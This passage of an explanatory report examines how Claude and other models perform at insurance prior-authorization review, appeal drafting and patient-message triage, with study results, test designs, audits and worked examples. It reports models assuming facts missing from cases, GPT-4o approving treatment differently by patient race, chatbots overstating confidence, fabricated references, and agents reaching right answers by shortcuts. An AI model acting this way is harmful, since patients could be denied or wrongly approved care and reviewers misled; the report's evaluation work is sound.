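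Overall accuracy ranged from 77.9% to 88.7%. The models did well on patients who clearly qualified or clearly didn't, but they recognized only 45–70% of the incomplete cases. Claude Opus 4.6 called 31 of the 74 incomplete cases eligible. In Anthropic's skill, that would mean recommending approval for 31 requests that should be pended.

Across all six models, 83% of the errors came from filling in missing information. For example, the rules cover the drug topotecan for recurrent cervical cancer only as a second treatment. If the case doesn't include whether the patient has already had a first treatment, the correct answer is that coverage can't be determined yet, but a model may assume the patient has had one. The models also overlooked conditions in subheadings and footnotes, such as a rule that only hospitals with certain specialists may prescribe some of the drugs.

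Seo and colleagues tried to reduce these errors by telling the models to check each condition step by step, but this made no significant difference. Converting the rules from PDF to plain text made the results worse, and both Claude models' scores fell by more than 10 percentage points. A payer should therefore test its policies in the file format its reviewers will use.

Each incomplete case lacked only one or two facts, which made the invented cases harder than ordinary requests. But the models also received a neat list of facts and didn't have to find them in a chart, which made the task easier. The study didn't measure how often human reviewers make the same mistakes.

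The simulated payer reviews in χ-Bench came with longer instructions and more steps. At least one practicing healthcare worker reviewed the correct answer for each case. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 passed only 17.3% of its attempts, against 41.3% for Opus 4.6. With just 25 cases, some of that gap could be chance. Still, a payer shouldn't assume that a newer model will do better with its instructions. (Backlist's *Claude Code sets a CHI-Bench healthcare-agent record* credits the later Opus 4.8 with a new high but gives no score.)

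Chen and colleagues also ran each case three times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 34.7% of all attempts, but it passed all three attempts on only 16.0% of the cases. Testing each case only once can therefore make a tool look more reliable than it is.

Results also depend on whether the scorer counts steps or whole tasks. In HealthAdminBench, agents worked through 135 simulated tasks for providers, including 60 prior authorizations. Bedi and colleagues counted a task as a success only if every step was correct. GPT-5.4 had the highest score on single steps, at 82.8%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on whole tasks, at 36.3%. Coverage reviews can show a similar gap. If Claude judges each of five criteria correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all five right in 77% of requests.

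Reported results are better for narrower tools. Dutta (2026), in *Implementation and Evaluation of an AI-Based Prior Authorization Assistant*, found that at Duke's health system, accuracy was 100% for requests for the multiple sclerosis drug Ocrevus and 99% for Botox for migraine. DIHI's *Using AI to Reduce the Burden of Prior Authorizations* explains that Duke built a separate tool for each drug, combining live chart data with the payer's criteria. These are the project's own early results, and the tools prepare requests for a provider, but the results suggest that a payer should begin with one well-defined service.

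### Bias when the facts are thin

A model can also treat medically identical patients differently. In *Disparities in AI-Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o act as an insurer's reviewer for patients with tongue cancer. It had to approve either a complex transplant of forearm tissue or a simpler skin graft to repair the tongue after surgery. Across 19,900 runs, the researchers kept the medical facts the same and varied details such as age, race, zip code and substance use.

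Among 30-year-old men, the model approved the transplant for 73% of Asian patients, 60% of White patients and 30% of Black patients. Its explanations in that part of the study didn't mention race. The results for income were less consistent, with approval rates ranging from 17% to 64% in poor zip codes and from 36% to 49% in rich ones.

The researchers had deliberately left out the facts that a surgeon would use to choose. When they added the expected size of the wound and a statement that the transplant should work better, the model approved it for at least 98% of patients in every group defined by age, sex, race or social status. It still approved fewer patients who used substances, with rates of 90% for smokers, 77% for drinkers and 60% for people who used illegal drugs.

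The study tested GPT-4o, an old model, on choosing between two reasonable operations, which is a different task from checking a request against written criteria. It is still useful for designing a test because it shows where bias is most likely. Irrelevant details can affect the result much more easily when a criterion is vague, such as "appropriate for the patient", than when it is specific, such as "six weeks of physical therapy".

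### What companies using Claude have reported

Organizations that already use Claude could supply better evidence, but those in Anthropic's announcement and in the Optum deal have offered mostly plans and endorsements. Pennic (2026), in *Optum Partners with Anthropic to Deploy Claude Across Healthcare Claims*, describes the July agreement as part of a $3 billion AI program at UnitedHealth Group for 2026 and 2027. Clinicians will be able to accept, edit or dismiss each of Claude's suggestions, and Pennic writes that they can do so "in milliseconds". The software may be that fast, but clinicians need longer to check a patient's record.

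One of the two products in the plan, a billing system called Optum Integrity One, already has more than 100 health plan customers, but that number doesn't measure what Claude adds to the product. Optum's announcement, as Pennic reports it, includes no error rate or measured time savings for Claude.

Anthropic's launch announcement features customers including Banner Health, a US hospital system. The first customer statement, apparently Banner's, praises Anthropic's focus on safety and gives no results. In another, the software company Commure credits its notes tool, which uses Claude, with saving clinicians millions of hours a year. Commure doesn't explain how it got that number, and writing visit notes is a different task from judging coverage.

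A payer considering a vendor's product should ask how many requests the vendor tested, who decided the correct answers, and how many of the product's recommended approvals were wrong. If the vendor can't answer, the payer will have to find out from its own files.

### Building a test from past requests

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) starts with basic questions for any study: what it is meant to find out, what will count as a correct answer, and whether there are enough cases. A payer testing this skill wants to know how often Claude recommends approval when the criteria don't support it, and how often it pends a request that it should approve.

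The test has to use the payer's own criteria. Becker's Payer Issues' *Major insurers share prior authorization requirements for just 14% of services* reports a comparison of Aetna, Humana and UnitedHealthcare, in which only 14% of the procedure codes that needed approval from at least one insurer needed it from all three. Good test results with one insurer's policies are therefore weak evidence that reviews will be accurate with another's.

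For its first test, a payer could use several hundred past requests for one service, such as back MRIs. Claude should get only the documents the practice sent with the original request. Staff have to remove the old decision, the reviewer's notes and anything that arrived later, since these could reveal the answer. Real requests contain patient data, so the payer also needs to run the test in a setup that its business associate agreement covers.

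A random sample will contain few requests that should fail. The payer can add more from its files, and it can also make incomplete requests by removing a document from complete ones. For example, it can test the back scan request with and without its therapy discharge note.

To establish the correct answers, two clinicians should judge each request separately, without seeing the old decision or Claude's recommendation, and mark the page that supports each criterion. A third clinician settles disagreements. The old decisions shouldn't be used as the correct answers because some of them will be wrong, like the mistaken denials that federal auditors found in Medicare Advantage.

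Clinicians reviewing the same requests will often disagree. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Gatekeeping in Referrals to Specialized Care* studied software that authorizes referrals or returns them for more information. Human reviewers in the study agreed on 79.8% of cases, which the researchers rated as only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. A payer that compared Claude with a single reviewer couldn't tell Claude's mistakes from that reviewer's. If clinicians still disagree about a request after discussing it, the criterion is probably vague, and the payer should rewrite it before testing anyone on it.

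Other reviewers should decide the same requests in their usual way, without Claude, so that the payer can compare their error rate with Claude's. A score of 90% for Claude could be better or worse than the current process.

The payer should use part of the sample to improve the skill's instructions and keep the rest unseen until the final test. Otherwise, the instructions may fit only the sample cases. It should run each request three times, each time in a new session, and record the model and skill version. It should also set the error rates it will accept before it sees any results.

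### Scoring the results

The payer needs to count wrong approvals and needless pends separately, because a wrong approval can lead it to pay for care the patient doesn't need, while a needless pend delays care the patient should get. If the payer uses strict mode, it also has to count wrong denials.

The scorer should compare Claude's evidence with the pages the clinicians marked. Scale AI's *CliniCARE-Bench* grades each investigation as well as its answer, because an agent can reach the right answer by a shortcut. When Scale AI stopped giving credit for right answers reached this way, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from among the leaders to below all but one of the Claude and Codex systems. In the back scan case, counting the weeks since the first therapy visit would lead Claude to the right recommendation, but it would also lead Claude to recommend approval for a patient who never went back.

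Checking results separately for each service can reveal problems that are not visible in the overall figure. If Claude handles 950 scan requests well and 50 rehabilitation requests badly, the overall result will still look good. Care after a hospital stay is worth testing separately because federal inspectors found far higher denial rates for it in June 2026, according to AcademyHealth.

To test for bias, staff can copy a request, change only the patient's race, age, zip code or history of substance use, and run both versions several times. The recommendation should change only if the policy makes that detail relevant. The payer should also compare error rates between groups of real patients, but the rates for small groups are imprecise. If Claude makes no errors on 20 patients, its true error rate for that group could still be as high as 14%.

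### A worked example with 1,000 requests

Suppose a payer tests Claude on 1,000 invented requests, of which 850 meet the criteria. The other 150 fail a criterion or lack a necessary document:

| Correct answer | Claude recommends approval | Claude pends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the criteria | 765 | 85 | 850 |
| Doesn't meet them | 9 | 141 | 150 |
| Total | 774 | 226 | 1,000 |

Claude is right on 906 of the 1,000 requests, or 90.6%, while a program that approved everything would be right on 85%. The separate error rates for approvals and pends are more useful than this overall score. Nine of the 774 recommended approvals (1.2%) are wrong, and 85 of the 226 pends (38%) are needless.

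Few of Claude's approvals are wrong, partly because few requests fail the criteria. Claude approves 6% of the requests that fail. If 300 of the 1,000 requests failed and Claude's error rates stayed the same, 2.8% of its approvals would be wrong. A payer that added extra failing cases to its test therefore has to apply the error rates to its normal mix of requests to estimate how many approvals will be wrong.

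The 6% may also be too low. Claude Opus 4.6 classified 42% of the incomplete Korean cases as eligible. At that rate, it would wrongly approve 63 of these 150 requests, and 7.6% of its approvals would be mistakes.

**Time saved.** Suppose a full review takes 45 minutes. Reviewers check each recommended approval more quickly but give every pend a full review:

| Method | Checking approvals | Reviewing pends | Total | Saved |
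|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review of everything | – | – | 750 hours | – |
| 5 minutes per approval | 64.5 hours | 169.5 hours | 234 hours | 516 hours (69%) |
| 15 minutes per approval | 193.5 hours | 169.5 hours | 363 hours | 387 hours (52%) |

Both methods save a lot of time, but the average review still takes 14 or 22 minutes, depending on the method, well above the skill's advertised 5 minutes. The needless pends alone take up 64 hours. If reviewers wait five minutes for Claude on each request, they lose another 83 hours, although they could avoid most of that by running requests in advance.

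The longer check takes an extra 129 hours. At best, it catches nine wrong approvals that the shorter one would miss, or about 14 hours of work for each. That may be worthwhile for spinal surgery but excessive for an inexpensive scan.

The payer can find out what each check catches by mixing requests with known errors into the reviewers' test cases. If reviewers catch eight of ten wrong approvals with a 15-minute check but only two with a 5-minute check, most of the extra time the shorter check saves comes from not reading the record. The payer should also measure review time by randomly assigning some requests to review with Claude and others to review without it.

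### Audits after launch

Before Claude's recommendations affect any decisions, the payer can run Claude alongside the normal process for a few weeks and compare the results. This also tests Claude on new requests, which may involve scanned faxes, unusual plans or recent policy changes that the old requests didn't.

Once reviewers start using the recommendations, the payer should regularly have clinicians re-review random samples of approvals and pends without knowing the first decision. Appeals can't replace these audits because appeals reveal some wrong denials but almost no wrong approvals.

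If clinicians check 300 randomly chosen approvals and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance of containing no errors (0.99^300). Dividing three by the number of approvals checked gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. For a payer with 100,000 approvals a year, a 1% error rate would mean 1,000 mistakes. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks without an error.

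Small audits can miss errors. In the worked example, where 1.2% of approvals are wrong, a sample of 100 would contain no errors about 31% of the time. A payer that audits 100 approvals each month should combine several months of results before relaxing its checks.

The payer should also repeat the original test whenever it changes the model, the skill, a connector or a coverage policy. Even a model upgrade should be tested, since Opus 4.7 scored lower than Opus 4.6 on χ-Bench. If wrong approvals exceed the limit the payer set in advance, it should return every request to full review until staff find the cause.

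These audits measure whether decisions follow the policy, but the policy itself may be too strict. *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* (Bair), an article on Medicare's WISeR pilot, argues that evaluations should include outcomes that matter to patients. For the back scan, a payer could track how long patients wait after a request is pended, how many never get the scan, and how many later need urgent care for the same problem.

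## Writing and processing appeals

When a payer sends a denial, the provider's staff first need to establish whether it refused prior authorization or a claim.

Challenges to a refused authorization and an unpaid claim can follow different routes. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), an audit by the inspector general of the federal health department, explains the routes in Medicare Advantage. A patient can appeal a refused authorization to the plan. A provider in the plan's network contests an unpaid claim through the plan's own dispute process, set out in its provider manual, while a provider outside the network can file an appeal.

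Vanneman (2025) notes in *Prior Authorization in Medicaid* that plans sometimes refuse to pay for care they approved because the bill or the documents don't match the approval. For example, if a plan approved a back MRI without contrast dye and the hospital billed for one with it, an appeal letter about the patient's pain wouldn't help, because it wouldn't address the mismatch.

The reason for the denial determines what to send:

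| Kind of denial | Example | What the reply needs |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative | The plan finds no authorization on file | The authorization number and dates |
| Coding | The claim has a code that is no longer valid | A corrected claim, if the record supports the new code |
| Medical necessity | The plan thinks a cheaper kind of care would do | Evidence on the criterion the plan applied |

In one case from the audit, a plan refused to pay $668 for radiation therapy because its system didn't recognize the dates the plan had authorized. The provider sent a screenshot of the approval, and the plan paid. Claude could help find an approval like that, but a three-page clinical letter would only have delayed the appeal.

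Some denial reasons are ambiguous. "Insufficient documentation" may mean that a page is missing, or that the reviewer read every page and wasn't convinced. Claude should quote the reason and match it to a criterion before drafting the appeal. If it can't find a match, someone should call the payer.

### Levels and deadlines

Medicare's guide for patients, *Appeals in Medicare health plans*, gives the Medicare Advantage deadlines below. The commercial column shows the federal limits for most employer and individual plans. State law or the plan may be more generous, so staff should check the denial letter.

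| Step | Medicare Advantage | Commercial plan |
|---|---|---|
| File the first appeal | 65 days from the date on the denial notice | 180 days from receiving the notice |
| Plan decides, care not yet given | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent |
| Plan decides, payment | 60 days | 60 days |
| Move to outside review | Automatic if the plan upholds any part of the denial | The patient must ask within four months |
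| Outside reviewer decides | 30 days, 60 for payment, or 72 hours if urgent | 45 days, or 72 hours if urgent |

For drugs that clinicians administer, a Medicare Advantage plan and the outside reviewer each have seven days to decide an appeal. A doctor can file the first appeal for a patient who hasn't had the care yet. The plan must treat an appeal as urgent if a doctor asks it to, according to CMS's *Reconsideration by the Medicare Advantage (Part C) Health Plan*.

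Outside review of a commercial plan's denial mainly covers disputes that involve medical judgment, so a coding dispute usually goes no further than the plan's internal appeals. The outside reviewer's decision binds the plan.

A Medicare Advantage case has three further levels: a judge at the Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals, the Medicare Appeals Council and a federal court. The patient has 60 days to appeal to each one. In 2026 the amount in dispute must be at least $200 to go before the judge and $1,960 to go to court. Medicaid patients who lose their plan's internal appeal can ask for a state fair hearing, and some can also get an outside medical review.

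CMS's 2026 flow chart, *Medicare Managed Care (Part C – Medicare Advantage)*, gives the wrong deadline for filing a first appeal. It allows 60 days, but CMS's *Medicare Managed Care Appeals & Grievances* page records the change to 65 days in November 2024. If Claude finds the chart in a web search, a practice could give up on an appeal it still has time to file.

### Appealing a denied nursing stay

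One patient in the 2022 audit was in the hospital with bedsores and a painful bacterial skin infection. The patient couldn't carry out daily activities, could stand for only a few minutes, and could no longer walk even with a rolling walker. The hospital asked to transfer the patient to a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. The plan refused, saying that home health services could meet the patient's needs.

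A hospital preparing this appeal with Claude would start from that reason. The plan claimed that the patient could get care at home, not that the patient didn't need it, so a letter proving how sick the patient was wouldn't address the denial.

Next, staff need the exact criterion, which for nursing facility stays is in the Medicare Benefit Policy Manual. The CMS connector covers only Part B, and these stays come under Part A, so someone has to give Claude the relevant chapter. Broadly, the patient must need skilled nursing or therapy every day, and it must be impractical to provide that care outside a facility.

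Claude then searches the chart for evidence on each part:

| Part of the criterion | Facts in this case | What the letter still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing or therapy | Infection, bedsores, lost ability to walk | Wound care orders and the therapist's plan |
| Every day | The auditing physicians found a daily need | Orders that give the frequency |
| Impractical at home | Can stand for only a few minutes | What help is available at home, and how often a nurse could visit |

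Help with washing and dressing doesn't count as skilled care by itself. Even if every sentence is true, an appeal could therefore be denied if it focuses on the patient's helplessness and omits the wound care.

This appeal doesn't need published studies because it is about what one patient needs. A PubMed search is worthwhile when a rule allows for published evidence, as the Group III oxygen policy does, or when the plan calls a treatment experimental.

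With invented page numbers, the central paragraph could read:

> The plan denied this stay, saying that home health services could meet the patient's needs. Those services are intermittent, but the patient needs wound care and therapy every day (orders, page 4). The patient can stand for only a few minutes and can no longer walk with a rolling walker (therapy evaluation, page 7).

Before the doctor signs, a staff member opens every source cited in the letter. They find each cited sentence in the chart, check that policy wording is current and that no quotation stops before an exception, and confirm that each paper exists and read the passage that supports the claim. Language models can invent references with real journals and plausible authors, and a payer that finds one has good reason to doubt the rest of the letter. The safest rule is that Claude may cite only documents it has been given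 or records it has just retrieved, and that staff delete any citation they can't open.

The doctor should also ask for an urgent decision, since the patient is in the hospital and a standard decision can take up to 30 days. If the plan offers a "peer-to-peer" call, in which the treating doctor talks to one of the plan's clinicians, the doctor can use the evidence table as notes.

In the real case, the plan reversed its denial on appeal. The inspector general's physicians also concluded that the patient had met Medicare's requirements.

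Sometimes an appeal does better to challenge the plan's criterion. Another plan in the audit refused an MRI for a 91-year-old with worsening back pain and sciatica because the patient hadn't completed six weeks of treatment in the past three months. Medicare's national policy on MRIs has no such requirement, and the auditing physicians judged the scan necessary. Claude won't raise this point if it is told only to show that the patient meets the plan's criteria. For a Medicare Advantage patient, it should also compare the plan's rule with Medicare's.

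### Whether Claude's letters win more appeals

Anthropic claims in its launch announcement that Claude helps providers "build stronger appeals". The announcement gives no reversal rate for denials, no comparison with staff-written letters, and no count of invented references.

A high success rate would not be enough to support the claim, because Medicare Advantage plans already reverse most appealed denials, including 95% of those for nursing facility stays. A vendor whose letters won 95% of nursing facility appeals would match the existing average.

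A hospital can run a fairer test by randomly assigning denials of the same kind to a Claude draft or a staff letter, then comparing the reversal rates, the staff time including verification, and the errors a checker finds in each letter before it goes out. For nursing stays, the reversal rate is already almost as high as it can be, so any benefit would have to come from saving time or from appealing denials that staff currently don't appeal.

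The checker should look for missing evidence as well as false statements. In the studies of record summaries, models left out relevant facts more often than they invented them. An appeal that omits the therapy evaluation may look accurate to the doctor who signs it.

### Processing the appeal at the plan

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Timeframes and responsibility for reconsiderations* requires a Medicare Advantage plan to give a first-level appeal (legally, a "reconsideration") to someone who wasn't involved in the denial. If the plan denied the request for lack of medical necessity, that person must be a physician with expertise suited to the service.

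A new physician who reads Claude's old summary will not give the case a fresh review. If Claude missed the therapy discharge note the first time, the summary will still lack it. The plan should start a new session in an empty folder so that Claude can't pick up the earlier `assessment.json`. It should then supply the original documents, the denial notice and everything that came with the appeal.

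From these, Claude can prepare:

- a dated list of documents, marking those that arrived after the denial
- the full text of the coverage rule
- quotations for and against each criterion, with page numbers
- each argument in the appeal letter, and whether the page it cites supports it

This file should leave out the first review's MET and NOT_MET labels, confidence scores and recommended decision, along with the first reviewer's conclusions. The physician does have to look at them eventually, because under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reconsideration defined*, the appeal covers the denial, the evidence and findings behind it, and any new evidence. It makes sense for the physician to judge each criterion from the documents first, then open the earlier findings and record why the two results differ.

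The sample skill's rubric doesn't suit appeals. By default it recommends a pend when a patient fails a criterion, but an appeal has to end in a decision. The plan can sometimes take up to 14 extra days to decide, as it can for a first decision. A payer should replace the rubric's outcomes with "reverse", "reverse in part" and "uphold", and leave the choice to the physician. If the physician upholds any part of the denial, the plan must send the case file to the outside reviewer. Claude can organize that file, and staff can check that nothing is missing.

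The plan should also record why it reversed each denial. If the recorded reason is that new documents arrived, the denial may still have been a mistake, so someone should check whether the original request already justified approval. In the 2022 audit, a plan refused a CT scan for a patient with endometrial cancer and approved it five weeks after the original request, when the provider appealed with more information. The auditing physicians found that the original request had already contained enough. In such cases, the plan needs to correct its reviewers or its instructions to Claude, since asking practices for more paperwork won't prevent further mistakes.

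### What happens to 1,000 denials

Few patients and providers appeal. The figures below apply the rates from KFF for all services, and from two inspector general reports of June 2026 for care after a hospital stay, to 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials of each kind:

| Denied service | Appealed | Reversed | Upheld | Never appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 115 | 93 | 22 | 885 |
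| Skilled nursing facility, June 2024 | 180 | 171 | 9 | 820 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 310 | 133 | 177 | 690 |
| Long-term care hospital, June 2024 | 360 | 130 | 230 | 640 |

The top row also counts partial reversals. A similar row for 2025 isn't possible because insurers had to publish the share of appeals they granted (67% on average in Medicare Advantage) but not the share of denials that people appealed. KFF found large differences between insurers, with Centene reversing more than 90% of appealed denials and Kaiser Permanente 40%.

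Vanneman cites a review of Medicaid managed care in which patients appealed 11% of denials and took only 2% of those appeals on to a state fair hearing.

The nursing facility figures come from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which covers 19 insurers. Together they denied 12% of requests for nursing facility stays, but individual insurers' rates ranged from 0.4% to 23%. The insurers denied 40% of requests for skilled care for people who already lived in a nursing home.

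Half of the requests went through naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that reviews requests for insurers. It denied 14%, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. The nH Predict program in the lawsuit against UnitedHealthcare also comes from naviHealth, but these rates can't show whether software or staff made the decisions.

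The other report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, found much lower reversal rates for the two more expensive kinds of facility. For inpatient rehabilitation, the rate ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. The inspector general recommended that CMS regularly collect data on individual requests and find out why insurers differ so much. CMS did not explicitly accept or reject the recommendations.

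### Why the reversal rate is not an error rate

The 95% applies only to the nursing stay denials that were appealed. Of every 1,000 denials in the table, 180 were appealed and 171 of those were reversed. If every reversal corrected a mistake, plans wrongly denied at least 171 stays. Nobody reviewed the other 820 denials on appeal, so the true number could be anywhere from 171 to 991.

As with the 90% figure in the nH Predict lawsuit, the appealed cases are probably stronger than those that weren't appealed, and missing documents may explain some of the reversals. Plans may also reverse denials to protect their star ratings, the quality scores that Medicare publishes. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) points out that an upheld denial goes to the outside reviewer, and that losing there hurts those ratings. If few people appeal,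 an insurer might prefer to reverse the denials they challenge.

A random sample avoids most of these problems, so AcademyHealth considers the 2022 audit the more informative estimate. The inspector general drew 250 authorization denials and 250 payment denials from one week in June 2019 at 15 large insurers, and removed 70 that didn't qualify. Coding experts reviewed the rest, and physicians reviewed the cases that raised a question of medical necessity. The inspector general estimated that 13% of the authorization denials met Medicare's coverage rules, and that 18% of the payment denials met both those rules and the plan's billing rules.

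Plans wrongly refused authorizations mostly because they applied criteria that Medicare doesn't have or asked for documents they didn't need. Most wrong payment denials happened because staff overlooked something or claims systems were badly programmed.

The audit also found that insurers corrected few of their mistakes. Out of every 1,000 authorization denials, about 130 were inconsistent with Medicare's rules. Insurers reversed about 30 of those within three months, and the other 100 or so still stood.

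These figures predate a rule that took effect in 2024 and limits when plans can use their own criteria. They are also averages across all kinds of care. The error rate for nursing facility stays must be higher than 13% unless many of the 171 reversals were due to new evidence or a plan's wish to avoid outside review.

### Automation on both sides

Anthropic markets Claude to both sides of an appeal, and many insurers already use AI in the initial decision. Vanneman cites a survey by state insurance regulators in which roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of health plans reported using AI to support approvals, and about 8–12% reported using it to support denials.

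The worry is that practices and payers will each use their tools to cope with the other's. If an appeal letter takes five minutes to write, a practice has little reason not to appeal every denial. The payer then needs software to process the letters, and both sides spend more to argue over the same chart.

In Medicare Advantage, the outside reviewer would do much of the extra work. Plans now uphold the denial in about 90,000 of the 470,000 appeals they get each year. If people appealed half of the 4.1 million denials, and plans reversed only 60% of those because many of the new appeals were weak, plans would uphold 820,000 denials, all of which would go to outside review automatically. With nine times as many cases, the outside reviewer could give less careful reviews to the patients who most need them.

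But 885 of every 1,000 denials are never appealed. AcademyHealth lists the obstacles as time, paperwork and patients not knowing that they can appeal, and a denial often arrives when the patient is least able to deal with them. A letter that takes little effort to write removes some of these obstacles. In the 2022 audit, insurers reversed every mistaken authorization denial in the sample that someone had appealed. If Claude led people to appeal half of the 100 mistaken denials that stood in every 1,000, and plans reversed those too, 50 more patients would get their care. Across 4.1 million denials, that is about 205,000 patients a year, although the estimate relies on an error rate from 2019.

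Recent history gives the reply some support. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, and plans still reversed more than 80% of the appealed denials every year, so the additional appeals don't seem to have been noticeably weaker. But 11.5% is far below 50%, and at some point practices would run out of good cases to appeal.

A practice can get most of the benefit without needlessly adding to the volume of appeals by having Claude screen every denial and draft an appeal only when it can cite the criterion and the page that shows it is met. A payer can look for appeals that supply exactly the document its denial asked for and have a physician decide those the same day. To learn whether the extra appeals help, both should count how many denials are reversed. If appeals double but reversals barely increase, most of the extra appeals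 are achieving nothing. If reversals also double, the payer has been turning away patients who qualified and should look for the cause in its first reviews.

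## Sorting patient messages and coordinating care

Unlike denial letters, patient messages come without a reason or a deadline, so someone has to read each one to find out whether it is a refill request, a billing question or an emergency. The average patient wrote 2.5 portal messages in 2025, up from 0.99 in 2020, according to AONL's *Patient portal messages climb, altering care delivery*, which summarizes data from 2,067 hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Patient portal messages doubled since 2020, study finds* adds that clinic visits haven't fallen to match, so staff answer the extra messages on top of their usual appointments.

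Anthropic released no skill for sorting messages or tracking referrals, so a clinic has to write its own instructions. For messages, it is asking Claude to do three jobs, each with its own risk:

| Job | What Claude produces | Worst mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Rate urgency | A level, with the words that support it | An emergency waits in the queue |
| Route the message | The name of a queue, such as refills | The message sits with someone who can't answer it |
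| Draft a reply | Text for a clinician to edit | The patient follows wrong advice |

### Rating urgency

Primary care has no accepted scale for the urgency of messages, so Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, developed one with clinicians. Its six levels run from a need for emergency care to no need for medical attention. A clinic can start with fewer levels, as long as each one sets a time to respond:

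| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| Emergency | A nurse calls the patient at once |
| Same day | A clinician replies before the office closes |
| Routine | A clinician replies within three working days |
| No clinical question | Office staff reply within three working days |
| Unclear | A nurse reads the message next |

The procedure has six steps:

1. Ordinary software searches each new message for danger signs, such as chest pain, trouble breathing, weakness on one side or thoughts of suicide. A match goes straight to a nurse, and Claude can't lower its level.
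2. Claude reads the message along with the rest of the conversation and the patient's medications, diagnoses and recent procedures.
3. Claude picks one level and quotes the words that decided it, from the message or the record.
4. If Claude can't settle on a level, it picks "unclear".
5. A person reads every message by the end of the next working day, whatever its level. Claude changes only the order.
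6. At closing time, staff compare the number of messages received with the number that someone has closed or still has on a list under their own name. Any difference is a lost message.

The fixed rules are only a backup. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of keyword rules on 2,000 real messages, and the rules caught 10 of the 165 that physicians judged hazardous. Patients probably describe most dangers in words that keyword lists don't include.

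"Unclear" also needs a definition that doesn't depend on Claude's stated confidence. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), the chatbots rated their confidence "high" nearly 96% of the time, including all 23 times they rated an emergency too low. It is better to call in a nurse when two separate runs give different levels, the medication list is missing, or the patient wrote in a language the clinic hasn't tested.

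Gatto and colleagues propose ranking messages instead of assigning them urgency levels. A model compares two messages at a time and picks the more urgent one, and the message picked most often goes to the top of the inbox. This avoids having to define "urgent", which clinicians in different specialties do differently. An inbox of 30 messages needs 435 comparisons, which a computer can run overnight. But a nurse can't tell from a ranking alone whether to call a patient, because the top message on a quiet day may be trivial and the fifth on a bad day may be an emergency. Ranking works better for ordering messages within a level.

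### Routing to the right person

Routing comes after the urgency rating, because a message in the refill queue can also describe an emergency. Claude lists every request in the message and assigns each one to a queue, such as refills, scheduling, billing, forms or clinical questions. If a patient asks for a refill and also disputes a bill, two people need to see the message, and closing one request must not close the other.

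Each queue needs a named owner and a limit on how long messages can wait. Staff who receive a message by mistake should return it to a nurse instead of guessing which queue it belongs in, because the message has already lost time. Counting these returns also gives the clinic its routing error rate with no extra work.

Routing messages by topic is easier than rating their urgency, and older software did it fairly well. *OPTIC* (2025) describes models that the Mayo Clinic built in 2019, using more than 4,000 messages from three specialties, to separate messages about active symptoms from messages about logistics. Given one message of each kind, such a model would score the symptom message higher about 96% of the time. A clinic with many thousands of labeled messages may not need Claude to route them by topic.

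### Five messages sorted

These messages and records are invented:

| Message | Relevant record | Urgency | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "My March visit cost $240. I thought my plan covered it." | None | No clinical question | Billing |
| 2. "I have a week of blood pressure pills left. Can I get more?" | Prescription current, recent checkup normal | Routine | Refills |
| 3. "Please refill my inhaler. I've used it four times since lunch and I'm still wheezing." | Asthma | Emergency | Nurse, by phone |
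| 4. "Banged my head on a cupboard last night. Bit of a headache. Is ibuprofen OK?" | Takes warfarin, a blood thinner | Emergency | Nurse, by phone |
| 5. "Day three of a sore throat. No fever, eating and drinking fine." | No other conditions | Routine | Nurse |

The asthma medicine of the patient in message 3 has stopped working, so waiting three days for a new inhaler could be fatal. The message opens as a refill request, so a tool that sorts by the first sentence would put it next to message 2.

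Message 4 would look routine to almost anyone who had only the text. Warfarin makes bleeding inside the skull more likely after even a minor blow, and ibuprofen adds to the risk of bleeding. Claude can raise the message's level only if it has a current medication list. If the record is unavailable, the message should go to a nurse as "unclear", because with a head injury the missing facts could change the answer.

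### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages, of which 20 are urgent. A tool that catches 90% of the urgent ones finds 18 and misses 2. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, that adds 49 false alarms. The nurses get 67 flagged messages, of which 18 (27%) are urgent.

The clinic can make the tool flag more messages or fewer. The rates in the first and last rows below are invented to show the trade-off:

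| Setting | Urgent caught | Urgent missed | False alarms | Total flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags only clear cases (75% caught, 2% false alarms) | 15 | 5 | 20 | 35 | 43% |
| Original setting (90%, 5%) | 18 | 2 | 49 | 67 | 27% |
| Flags anything doubtful (95%, 15%) | 19 | 1 | 147 | 166 | 11% |

If a nurse spends three minutes on each flag, the original setting takes about 3.4 hours and the most cautious one 8.3 hours. In the extra five hours, the nurse finds one more urgent message. That could be worth the time if the message is the one about the inhaler, but nurses who see about eight false alarms for every real one may start to skim. The clinic should choose the setting based on how many misses it can accept, then check that it has enough staff to review the flags.

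Claude has no setting for the threshold, so a clinic changes it by rewriting the instructions ("if in doubt, choose the higher level") or by changing which levels trigger a flag. After either change, the clinic has to measure both error rates again.

### Tests on real messages

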